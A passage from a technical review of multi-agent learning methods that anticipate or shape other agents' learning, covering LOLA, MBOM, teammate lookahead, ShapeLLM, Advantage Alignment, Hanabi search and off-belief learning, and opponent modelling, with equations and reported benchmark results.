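An ordinary learner would use only the first gradient. In the extra term, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ shows which changes in agent 2's policy would benefit agent 1, and the mixed derivative shows how agent 1's policy alters the step that agent 2 takes. Agent 1 has some influence over that step because, as OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* explains, agent 2 learns from rewards and observations that agent 1 can affect.

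Suppose robots A and B each settle on a place to wait along a corridor, A at position $x$ and B at position $y$. B does best beside A, so its value is $-(y-x)^2/2$, and its learning step size is 0.5. A wants B at position 1, where the crates arrive, but A's own work is at position 0, and straying from it has a cost $c$. A's value is therefore

$$V^A=-\tfrac12(y-1)^2-\tfrac{c}{2}x^2.$$

Both robots start at 0. A's ordinary gradient is $-cx=0$, so an ordinary learner would stay there. But B's next step is $0.5(x-y)$, so each unit A moves towards the crates brings B half a unit closer to them. At the start, B's movement is worth $1-y=1$ to A per unit. The learning-aware gradient is therefore $0 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and A moves towards the crates to lead B there.

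A would not find this by only predicting B's next step. B is already beside A, so its predicted step is zero, and A's best response is to stay at 0 too. Foerster and colleagues draw the same contrast with an earlier method by Zhang and Lesser, in which an agent predicts the other's update and learns a best response to it, and they consider differentiating through the update crucial for reciprocity to emerge.

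The example also shows that LOLA can stop short of the best outcome. With $c=1$, A moves to 1/3 and stops, and B joins it there. This raises A's value from −0.5 to about −0.28, but leading B to 1/2 would raise it to −0.25. A stops too early because LOLA accounts only for B's next step, which covers half the distance between them, although B will eventually cover all of it.

### What LOLA achieved and where its assumption fails

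Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. An agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, so the researchers could calculate the gradients exactly.

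| Pair of learners | Average reward of each |
|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 and −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 and −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 and −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 and −1.17 |

Two naive learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner scored higher than its partner, but the partner scored higher than it would have with another naive learner. Tit-for-tat fell from 81% to 66% when the agents estimated their gradients from sampled games instead of calculating them.

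The Coin Game was a harder test, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins of either colour. When LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. When each agent had to infer the other's parameters from its behaviour, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from collecting coins regardless of colour.

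Inferring the parameters introduces an error that remains even when the agent predicts behaviour accurately, because many different settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour. For instance, swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the behaviour. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, identify a broader problem, which is that LOLA's update depends on how the network encodes a policy. They report that LOLA often fails to learn reciprocity with neural networks, especially when the agent has to model the other's policy.

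LOLA's assumption about how the other agent learns can also be wrong. In the corridor, if B's policy is fixed at 0, A will still move to 1/2 to try to draw B along, and A's value will fall to about −0.63, below the −0.5 it would get by staying put. If B does learn but A assumes a step size of 2, A leads it to 2/3, past the best point. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call the assumed step size the look-ahead rate in *COLA* and note that it may differ from the real one.

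Willi and colleagues mainly object that when two LOLA agents learn together, each wrongly treats the other as naive. They call this "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. They also point out that the extra term may be nonzero at a stable point of ordinary learning, so LOLA can push agents away from where they would otherwise have settled. This helps in the corridor, because position 0 is such a point and A does better by leaving it. Elsewhere it could push the agents away from a good outcome.

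An agent could instead assume that the other uses LOLA. This second-order version requires third derivatives, and its assumption is wrong again if the other agent makes the same change. In the prisoner's dilemma, using it against an ordinary LOLA agent lowered both agents' rewards. Foerster and colleagues take this as a sign that agents would gain nothing from an arms race, although they tested only gradient-based learners in one small game.

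### Imagining the other agent's best response

*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) presents MBOM, a method that estimates what the other agent would do if it had already learned to respond well, so it doesn't have to guess that agent's gradient step. The paper's "opponents" include collaborators.

Before meeting the agents it will be tested with, the MBOM agent trains alongside a varied set of others. From this experience it learns a forward model, which also predicts rewards, and a model of how the other agent acts. This is the level-0 model. MBOM then builds higher levels by simulation:

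1. For each action the other agent could take now, the algorithm draws random sequences of that agent's next $k$ actions and simulates them in the forward model. The MBOM agent follows its own policy in these rollouts, given what the level-0 model predicts.
2. The algorithm finds the sequence that earns the other agent the most reward and records its opening action as the best response. Formally, it picks

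$$a_t^{o*}=\arg\max_{a_t^o}\;\max_{a^o_{t+1},\dots,a^o_{t+k}}\;\sum_{j=0}^{k}\gamma^j\,r^o_{t+j},$$

where $r^o$ is the other agent's predicted reward and the second maximum runs over the sampled sequences.

3. It trains a copy of the level-0 model on these best responses, which gives a level-1 model.
4. The simulated MBOM agent now responds to the level-1 model. The algorithm finds the other agent's best response to that, and so obtains level 2.

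No single level need be right, so MBOM mixes them. Each imagined policy $\tilde\pi_m$ gets more weight if it gave a high probability to the action that the other agent really took:

$$p(m\mid a^o)=\frac{\tilde\pi_m(a^o\mid s)\,p(m)}{\sum_i\tilde\pi_i(a^o\mid s)\,p(i)}.$$

Suppose level 0 predicts that B will come when signalled with probability 0.3, and level 1 predicts 0.9. If A begins with equal confidence in both and B comes, the weight on level 1 rises to 0.9/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.75. If B comes again, it rises to 0.9. In practice, MBOM averages these values over the last ten steps and reduces the differences between them, so the weights change more slowly.

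The researchers tested MBOM mostly in competitive games. In a football task, the agent is a goalkeeper facing a shooter. Some shooters had a fixed policy, some kept learning with PPO, and some learned to predict and respond to the goalkeeper's action. Each test lasted 100 episodes. The table gives the goalkeeper's win rates. LOLA-DiCE is a version of LOLA with a different gradient estimator, and Meta-MAPG trains an agent in advance to adapt to others' updates and influence them.

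| Goalkeeper | Fixed shooter | Shooter learning with PPO | Shooter predicting the goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |
| LOLA-DiCE | 33.0% | 25.2% | 18.4% |
| Meta-MAPG | 44.4% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| MBOM | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |

MBOM is well ahead even against fixed shooters, which don't learn, so part of its advantage must come from something other than anticipating learning. A better test of the simulation is to remove the higher levels. An agent with only the level-0 model did about as well as full MBOM against fixed opponents, but clearly worse against opponents that learned or predicted. Training the higher levels on random actions instead of best responses also hurt performance against opponents that predicted. Giving every level the same weight produced middling results.

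MBOM needs to know the other agent's rewards, but not its learning algorithm or parameters. It can work out the rewards if they are identical or opposite to its own, and otherwise has to observe them. It also assumes that the other agent improves towards a best response. An agent that learns slowly from its own rewards may not resemble any of the imagined levels, and Yu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a PPO learner has no counterpart among them. They prove that the weights approach the right values as observations accumulate, but the proof assumes that the true policy is one of those imagined. In the tests, the weights did not always settle on the expected level, even against fixed opponents. The mixture still worked well, but its weights do not reliably show how the other agent reasons.

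Errors also pass from one level to the next, because each level starts from the one below it. Two, three and four levels performed similarly. The best rollout length depended on the game, and longer rollouts helped more where rewards were rare.

The researchers also tested MBOM on a prey escaping from three predators, which it treats as a single agent with a joint action. MBOM did well, but when the predators predicted the prey's actions, LOLA-DiCE and Meta-MAPG did worse than plain PPO. A bad prediction of how others will learn can therefore do more harm than no prediction. The number of rollouts MBOM needs also rises steeply with the number of agents, and treating several agents as one assumes that they cooperate.

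There is little evidence on actual teammates. The cooperative test was the Coin Game with both agents maximising the sum of their rewards, so neither had an incentive to take the other's coins. MBOM did slightly better than PPO, which already learned to cooperate quickly.

### Training with predicted teammates

In a team that trains together, the algorithm has access to each teammate's real policy and learning rule, so it has less to estimate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this access in *Efficient Multi-Agent Cooperation Learning through Teammate Lookahead* to address what they call teammate delay. In their example, a cook is making hamburgers, so the purchaser learns to buy hamburger ingredients. In the same update, the cook learns to make a vegetable salad. Each change is an improvement given what the other used to do, but together they leave the cook with the wrong ingredients.

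They derive a bound on how far the result of an update can fall short of what the training objective suggested. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the distance between the policies that collected the training data and the policies that come out of the update. The penalty would vanish if the agents could train on data from their teammates' next policies. This is circular, since those policies depend on the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore settle for an approximation and repeat this cycle:

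1. Update a forward model with stored experience from the real environment.
2. Run the current policies inside the model, and carry out one ordinary policy update on the simulated data. The results are the predicted policies.
3. Run the predicted policies in the real environment.
4. Go back to the current policies and update them on this real data, with a correction for the fact that different policies collected it.

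The purchaser would thus practise with a cook who already makes salads. The real update still starts from the old policies, so a poor prediction gives the agents less suitable practice partners but does not directly replace their policies.

Teammate lookahead predicts a teammate's update but does not differentiate through it. When both agents share one value $V$, it still captures the correction that LOLA makes, because a change that helps the teammate also helps the agent. For a small step, predicting the teammate's update and adapting to it adds $(\Delta\theta^2)^T\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V$ to the ordinary gradient. Since $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\nabla_{\theta^2}V$, this is exactly LOLA's extra term. The corridor example, where prediction alone would miss a great deal, depended on A and B having different values.

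Chen, Chen and colleagues added lookahead to HAPPO, a version of PPO that updates the agents one after another so that later agents can account for earlier updates. HAPPO is a demanding baseline because it already addresses part of the delay. In the robot tasks, each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated body. The scores are averages over five seeds.

| Robot and number of agents | HAPPO | HAPPO with lookahead |
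|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | 2,471 | 3,393 |
| Ant, 4 | 2,120 | 2,858 |
| Half-cheetah, 2 | 2,910 | 3,316 |
| Half-cheetah, 3 | 3,016 | 3,687 |
| Walker, 2 | 2,545 | 2,048 |
| Walker, 3 | 2,781 | 2,671 |

Lookahead also improved results on two of the three football tasks. The success rate for corner kicks rose from 49% to 63%, but in a task with three attackers and a goalkeeper it fell from 86% to 82%. On three StarCraft maps, the win rate rose by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. Lookahead did better than HAPPO in nine of the twelve tasks, though several of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

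The researchers suspect that the walker is hard to model because it has to keep its balance. They also measured how close the predicted policies came to the policies the agents went on to learn. In all three kinds of robot, the predicted policies were closer than the current ones. This includes the walker, where lookahead lowered the scores, so a prediction can be closer to what agents will learn without improving training.

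Simulating two or four updates instead of one reduced final performance in both tasks the researchers tried, although it sped up early learning for the half-cheetah. The forward model had learned from older policies, so it became less reliable as the simulated policies diverged from them. This error adds to the usual compounding error.

The method assumes that teammates will learn with the same algorithm that the simulation uses. This holds by design when one system trains the whole team. If a different company trained the cook, the purchaser would not have the cook's policy or learning rule to simulate.

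### Learning to shape by watching real updates

In *Model-free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) introduce M-FOS, which gets the same kind of information from experience. They criticise LOLA for looking only a few steps ahead, treating other agents as naive, and needing access to the other agent's learning algorithm in order to differentiate through it. M-FOS instead treats the other agent's whole learning process as a game of its own.

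*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes one move in this larger game as the choice of a policy for an entire episode. The other players then update their parameters in their own way, and the next episode begins. An outer agent chooses the policies and learns which choices bring more reward over many updates. In the corridor, A could try waiting at 1/2 while B updated many times, and discover that this eventually brings more reward than waiting at 1/3. A would not need an equation for B's learning step.

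M-FOS makes no explicit assumption about the other agent's learning rule, but that agent must still update often enough for the shaper to observe the effects. The shaper also learns only about the partners it trains with. If a new partner responds differently to the same experience, a strategy that shaped earlier partners may have no effect or backfire.

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Two copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model play a repeated game, producing one token per move. One copy is a naive learner that updates with PPO after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updates only after a trial of five episodes and maximises its total reward over the trial. Its prompt contains the last pair of moves and a running count of earlier outcomes that carries over between episodes. The prompt therefore provides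 evidence that the partner is changing, although the shaper has no access to the partner's parameters.

In a stag hunt, both players earn 4 if they hunt a stag together. A player who hunts a stag alone earns nothing, while one who hunts a hare earns 3 or 1, depending on what the other does. Pairs of naive learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper, the pairs consistently learned to hunt stags and averaged 3.96 each. The shaper changed the policy its partner learned in a way that benefited both, as one would want in a team.

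The same method can also exploit a partner effectively. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, two naive learners earned 1.00 each, while a shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10. The shaper cooperated at first, then cooperated less while its partner kept cooperating, and finally defected almost all the time. By the end, the partner could have earned more by defecting, but it had probably almost stopped trying that move, so it had little experience to learn this from. This result depends on the weaknesses of a particular kind of learner, and a partner that computed a best response would not have kept cooperating.

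To see whether a shaper could also promote cooperation in this game, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised its own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and all pairs learned to cooperate. When they instead gave the shaper the sum of both players' rewards, the equilibrium was for the shaper to cooperate and its partner to defect. If the partner defects, the two players' rewards total 4 when the shaper cooperates but only 2 when it also defects, so the shaper does best by cooperating.

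A control experiment gave one naive learner running counts of the outcomes within each episode, but not the longer training horizon. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still defected. In the game of chicken, the player with the counts seemed to gain an advantage, but this reversed when the researchers changed the words its partner used for moves. The starting probabilities of those words had caused the apparent effect. The shaper, by contrast, succeeded against partners with three different starting tendencies in each game. However, the researchers trained a new shaper for each partner, so they did not test whether one shaper can handle an unfamiliar learner. The results also come from one small model choosing between two actions, and language models that could negotiate in sentences might influence each other differently.

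### Advantage Alignment

Another way to avoid simulating updates is to work out in advance what shaping would reward, and build the answer into ordinary training. Advantage Alignment does this with critics alone. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the formula, in which agent $i$ replaces its usual advantage with

$$A^{*,i}_t=A^i_t+\beta\gamma\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^i_k\Big)A^j_t.$$

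Here $A^i_t$ is agent $i$'s own advantage at step $t$, $A^j_t$ is how much the current actions benefit agent $j$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The inner sum measures how well the game has gone for agent $i$ so far, compared with its critic's predictions. The formula favours actions that help the other agents when that sum is positive and actions that hurt them when it is negative.

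Suppose A's last step had an advantage of +0.4 because B came to help. A can now take an action with an advantage of −0.1 for itself and +0.5 for B. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the modified advantage is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36 × 0.5 = +0.06, so A becomes more likely to help B in return. If A's last step had an advantage of −0.4, the result would be −0.26, and A would become less likely to help. The formula therefore produces reciprocity without a rollout of B's learning.

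The derivation assumes that other agents choose actions according to the returns they expect those actions to bring. This is looser than LOLA's assumption that other agents take one specific gradient step. It fails if a teammate's behaviour doesn't follow its expected returns, or if A's estimates of those returns are wrong. A may then reward or punish B without changing what B does.

The method makes sense mainly where the agents have separate interests. In a team with one shared reward, every agent has the same advantage $A_t$, and the formula only multiplies it by a factor that depends on how the game has gone so far. The agents learn more strongly from each step when the game has gone well, but if it has gone badly enough, the factor becomes negative and the formula favours actions that make the whole team worse off.

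Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk and investors decide which companies to fund. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment finished with more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, including PPO agents that received extra incentives for responsible investment. The original simulation was not much of a dilemma, so the researchers first made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective. The result applies to this modified version.

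### Adapting within a single game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can learn to shape one another without a special objective or a slower outer learner. They trained small recurrent networks in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a simple fixed policy with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. It had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it had.

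Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues trace the result through three further experiments:

- Agents trained only against the random fixed policies learned to identify their partner during a game and move towards a best response.
- The researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, in which it cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating while taking the larger share of the reward.
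- When two extorting agents trained together, each drew the other towards cooperation, first within games and then through changes to their networks.

The frozen agent adapts only through its memory, so other agents can influence its later actions, but an agent changes what its partner learns only when the networks update. Earlier methods needed a partner that visibly learned between episodes. Others can exploit an agent that adapts through memory in a similar way within a single game, and this creates the pressure that leads to cooperation.

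The agents assume nothing about a partner's learning algorithm, but they must train with varied partners and have a reason to identify them. When Weis and colleagues removed partners with fixed policies from training, the learners ended up defecting. They also defected when the researchers gave each learner its partner's identity, because it no longer needed to develop a general ability to adapt.

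Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods, only one of which uses simulation. In Predictive Policy Improvement, a single network learns to predict observations, rewards and the agent's own actions. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 further rounds and favours actions with higher predicted returns. These rollouts can include the partner's adaptation because the network bases its predictions on the full history. The other method, A2C, is a model-free actor-critic algorithm. Both methods led to cooperation with the mixed set of partners, so simulation was not necessary, but it may have made the outcome more stable. When two extorting agents trained together, those using A2C first moved towards cooperation but in some runs later went back to defecting.

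## Using simulated responses to choose an action during play

Most of the methods so far simulate teammates to train a policy, but an agent can also simulate them when choosing an action during play. It tries each available action in a model, predicts how its teammates would respond, and carries out the action with the best predicted result. This search needs no separate reward for influence, because a teammate's response matters only through its effect on the team's score. The search usually holds teammates' policies fixed, so it accounts for their next actions and later situations but not for what they learn.

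### Searching for a move in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to play each colour in order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a shared hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. A perfect game scores 25, and three failed plays reduce the score to zero.

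Hints can mean more than they literally state. In an example from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, the players agree to hint a colour only if the card is playable, so "green" also means "play this card". Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, call an agreed policy for the whole team a blueprint. Their search method, SPARTA, improves on a blueprint during play. In its simplest version, only one player searches:

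1. The searching player lists every hand it could be holding and gives each a probability, based on the cards it cannot see elsewhere.
2. After each move by its partner, it removes the hands that contradict a hint. It also works out what the blueprint would have told the partner to do on seeing each remaining hand, and removes those for which the partner would have moved differently.
3. On its own turn, it draws hands from the list according to their probabilities. For each legal move, it simulates the rest of the game, with everyone following the blueprint after that move.
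4. It picks the move with the highest average final score, but keeps to the blueprint unless the gain is more than 0.05 points.

If $B(h)$ is the probability of hand $h$, the value of move $a$ is

$$Q(a)=\sum_h B(h)\,Q_{\text{blueprint}}(h,a),$$

where $Q_{\text{blueprint}}(h,a)$ is the expected score if the hand is $h$, the player makes move $a$, and everyone then follows the blueprint. To save time, the algorithm stops simulating a move that looks clearly worse than the best one after at least 100 rollouts. This and the 0.05-point threshold together cut the number of rollouts tenfold.

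The table gives average scores in two-player games. SmartBot is a hand-written program, DQN is a network the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, and SAD was the previous best learned agent.

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| DQN | 23.45 | 24.30 | 24.49 |
| SAD | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

The differences look small because the scores are close to the maximum. With SAD as the blueprint, the share of perfect games rose from 56.1% to 71.1% when one player searched, and to 75.5% with joint search. Search by one player also helped teams of three, four and five.

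Lerer and colleagues prove that search cannot do much worse than the blueprint if it uses enough rollouts:

$$V_{\text{search}}-V_{\text{blueprint}}\ \ge\ -\frac{2T\Delta|A|}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here $T$ is the maximum number of moves, $\Delta$ the range of possible rewards, $|A|$ the number of actions and $N$ the number of rollouts per move. For a game with 40 moves, a 25-point range and 20 possible actions, guaranteeing a loss of at most one point would take 1.6 billion rollouts per move. Search on top of SmartBot used about 150,000 rollouts in a whole game, so the measured scores are much stronger evidence than the bound.

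### When both players search

Search by one player works even when its partner misreads a move. The partner responds as if every move came from the blueprint, but the rollouts use the partner's real policy, so they reproduce the misreading. If a green hint would make the partner play a useless card, the partner also plays that card in the simulated games.

The method fails when the partner also searches but does not account for the first player's search. Suppose player A's search chooses a green hint although the green card is not yet playable. Partner B assumes that A followed the blueprint, so B rules out every hand in which the green card is unplayable, including the hand it actually holds. All of B's later rollouts then start from wrong hands.

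In tests with SmartBot, B's list sometimes became empty, so Lerer and colleagues had to add some uncertainty about the partner's strategy. Even then, two players searching independently scored about 14, far below the blueprint's 22.99. Requiring a predicted gain of 0.2 points before leaving the blueprint raised their best result to 24.18, no better than when only one of them searched.

Joint search fixes the inferences by having the players agree on the search procedure and its random numbers as well as the blueprint. A's choice depended on B's cards, which B cannot see, so B repeats A's search for every hand B might hold. B then rules out the hands for which A would have chosen a different move. A does the same calculations to keep track of what B can infer.

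Early in a game, this could mean repeating the search for nearly 10 million hands. The players therefore postpone the calculation until the number of possible hands falls within a set limit. A later hint might reduce the number from 10 million to 100,000, for example. Until the players have caught up on the postponed calculation, B follows the blueprint and A can continue to search, so at least one player can always search.

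With SmartBot as the blueprint and a limit of 2,000 hands, joint search gained another 0.25 points. It used 52 million rollouts per game, about 350 times as many as search by one player. Raising the limit to 10,000 hands increased the number of rollouts to 180 million and added only 0.02 points. A game then took about 90 core-hours, compared with 2 when one player searched.

Search results can also be used to train a policy that takes less compute to run. Lerer and colleagues trained a network on 1.3 million games in which one player searched on top of SmartBot. The network scored 23.32 without search, keeping about a quarter of the improvement from search, and 24.37 when one player searched on top of it.

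SPARTA considers changing only one move at a time. Two players may need to change their moves together, but *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) estimates that looking two moves ahead, one for each player, would require SPARTA to search about $20^{20}$ joint policies. The paper's method instead keeps training the policy during the game for the current situation. It beat SPARTA whether one or both players searched, and the gains were largest in a harder version of Hanabi with only two hint tokens.

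### Partners with unfamiliar conventions

Search in SPARTA relies on knowing the partner's policy exactly. This assumption is reasonable for robots from one factory, but separately trained agents may use incompatible conventions. Hu and colleagues found that SAD agents scored 23.97 with copies of themselves but 2.52 with SAD agents from other training runs.

Off-belief learning addresses this during training, so its agents do not have to search during play. It trains a new policy $\pi_1$ to interpret past moves as if an older policy $\pi_0$ had made them, while expecting everyone to follow $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of a situation is therefore

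$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(\tau^i)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\big],$$

where $\tau^i$ is what player $i$ has seen and done, $\tau$ is a full history including the hidden cards, and $B_{\pi_0}$ gives the probability of each history if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ so far. If $\pi_0$ chooses moves at random, a green hint shows only that the card is green, because a random player's choice of hint reveals nothing else.

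The algorithm does this with fictitious transitions. At each step of a training game, it draws a hidden hand from a belief model trained on games played by $\pi_0$. It makes the agent's chosen move in this imagined game, gets a reply from the partner's current policy, and trains the agent on the imagined result. The real game continues separately and supplies the next situation. Conventions cannot form, because the imagined hand does not depend on any hidden meaning in the partner's earlier moves.

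Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and earn 0.5 points.

Agents trained by ordinary self-play learned to use the light as a code. They scored 10 with a partner that used the same code and −10 with one that used the opposite code. Off-belief agents removed the barrier and scored 10 − 5 = 5 with every partner trained with the same method. An agent that also expected Bob to act randomly in future would end the game, since showing him the pet wouldn't help.

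When the method is repeated, each new policy interprets past moves as if the previous policy had made them. This reintroduces conventions gradually and in the same way in every training run. The Hanabi results below include play with a network trained to imitate human players.

| Method | Same training run | Other runs of the same method | Human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
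| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-play, an earlier method, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent conventions, such as which colour stands for which message. Level 4 of off-belief learning nearly matches other-play in self-play and does about twice as well with the human imitator. But with a partner that communicated mainly through number hints, the score for off-belief learning fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4.

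Search can also adapt to human conventions. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), the search uses a blueprint policy that imitates human players and penalises departures from it. The resulting policy predicted human moves at least as well as the imitation policy and scored much higher in self-play.

Humans will still make moves that the blueprint does not predict, and an exact list of possible hands could then exclude the true one. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) replaces the list with a network that estimates the hidden cards. According to *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), such a network was originally meant to speed up the search, but it becomes critical when play departs from the assumed policy.

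### Predicting how other drivers respond

Turning left across traffic poses a similar problem, because another driver's reaction is uncertain. A planner can predict the other car's path for each candidate manoeuvre and choose the manoeuvre with the best expected result. The prediction must capture the manoeuvre's effect on the other car. A model trained on recorded traffic may confuse that effect with what the manoeuvre reveals about the situation.

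Li, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation*, simulate an intersection where conservative drivers yield with probability 0.9 and aggressive drivers with probability 0.1. The turning car receives a reward of +2 for completing the turn and −2 for a collision. If a failure to yield always caused a collision, the expected reward for turning now would be 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 in front of a conservative driver and −1.6 in front of an aggressive one. If waiting had an expected reward of zero, the car should turn only when it considers the driver more likely to be conservative than aggressive.

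The method in the paper does not score each manoeuvre in this way. It trains a policy by reinforcement learning and gives the policy information about the other drivers, including an interactivity score. To calculate this score for vehicle $i$, one network predicts the vehicle's path with one's own car present, and another predicts it with the car removed from the scene. The score is the squared distance between the two average paths:

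$$w^i=\big\lVert\hat\mu^{\,i}_{\text{with}}-\hat\mu^{\,i}_{\text{without}}\big\rVert^2.$$

Li and colleagues derive this from the KL divergence, which is proportional to the squared distance between the two predictions' means when both are normal distributions with the same fixed spread. They pre-train the network for the scene without the car on traffic in which that car never appears.

Removing one's own car from the prediction is a different comparison from changing its action. Suppose another driver slows down whenever one's own car is at the junction, whatever it does. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues would be zero, because every action gets the same response, but the interactivity score would be high. The score can therefore identify vehicles to watch, but not which manoeuvre would make them yield. It also measures only future influence, because if the other driver has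 already braked for one's own car, the prediction without the car still starts from the reduced speed.

Inferring whether drivers were conservative or aggressive, and whether they intended to yield, raised the average completion rate by 76.9% over ordinary reinforcement learning. Predicting paths and then adding the interactivity scores each raised it further. The scores served both as input to the policy and as weights that made the path predictions more accurate for responsive vehicles, so this comparison does not show which use helped.

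### How accurate the model of the other agent must be

Li and colleagues also deliberately mislabelled the other drivers. When they relabelled half of the drivers inferred to be conservative as aggressive, the car had fewer collisions but ran out of time more often. Relabelling aggressive drivers as conservative caused more collisions. The effect of an error therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

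The most systematic test, *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020), concerns opponents. It studied two planners in a simple real-time strategy game, each running 50 simulations per decision. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures and spends more simulations on promising moves. A rolling-horizon evolutionary algorithm randomly changes a complete plan and keeps the changes that improve the simulated result.

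In one experiment, the real opponent attacked only when it outnumbered the defenders by 10 to 1. The researchers gave the planners models of this opponent that assumed various ratios, from 1 to 1 upwards, and played 2,000 games with each model. The evolutionary planner benefited only if the assumed ratio was 9 to 1 or 10 to 1. With any lower ratio, it did better by assuming that the opponent would never move. Tree search did much better with any of the models than without one.

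Results were less favourable in a tournament. The table shows each planner's win rate against that same opponent and its average win rate against all the agents in its tournament. In the wrong model, the opponent attacks at 3 to 1 and never sends reinforcements.

| Planner | Opponent model | Win rate against this opponent | Tournament average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | None | 53.2% | 57.0% |
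| Evolutionary | Correct | 57.0% | 53.9% |
| Evolutionary | Wrong | 48.0% | 51.7% |
| Tree search | None | 49.6% | 53.4% |
| Tree search | Correct | 56.6% | 51.3% |
| Tree search | Wrong | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| Tree search | Opponent also uses tree search | 49.0% | 54.5% |

A model that is correct for one opponent is wrong for most others, so it raises the first figure and lowers the second. Tree search achieved its best average when it also chose the opponent's moves by tree search, without assuming a particular style of play. Each pairing had only 500 games, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

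Goodman and Lucas suspected that the evolutionary planner was more sensitive because its plans depended on the opponent's moves further into the future. Shortening its plans from four actions to one reduced this sensitivity but did not remove it. So even within one game, there is no general level of accuracy at which a model becomes useful. The figures may not apply to teammates, because their mistakes and surprises have different consequences from an opponent's.

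### Language-model agents that simulate a reply

Language models can predict a partner's reply without special training, so an agent can write out several possible conversations before it speaks. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) prompts a negotiating model to simulate what would follow each candidate message until the deal succeeds or fails, and to return the expected rewards.

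*SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds explicit uncertainty about the partner. Its agent keeps several hypotheses about what the other participants know, believe and want. For each proposed action, it predicts several replies under each hypothesis, estimates how much each outcome would advance its goal, and averages these estimates, weighted by probability. It then revises the action before carrying it out. Each simulated participant may use only the information the real one has, much as a simulated partner in Hanabi search must not see its own cards. After the real reply, the agent gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it well.

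SocialDreamer raised the model's goal score on SOTOPIA-Hard from 3.44, when it answered directly, to 4.49, a gain of about 31%. SOTOPIA-Hard is a set of difficult conversations in which the participants have private goals. Foresee and Act, which predicts only one next state for a proposed action, scored 3.58. The comparison does not separate the benefit of considering several replies from that of tracking hypotheses or revising the action.

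Simpler one-step predictions have had mixed results. *Social World Models* (2025) tested pairs of models in which one acted and the other supplied the prediction. Most pairs improved on the same benchmark, but some stayed about the same or got worse. A model that performed well as an agent was not necessarily good at supplying or using predictions.

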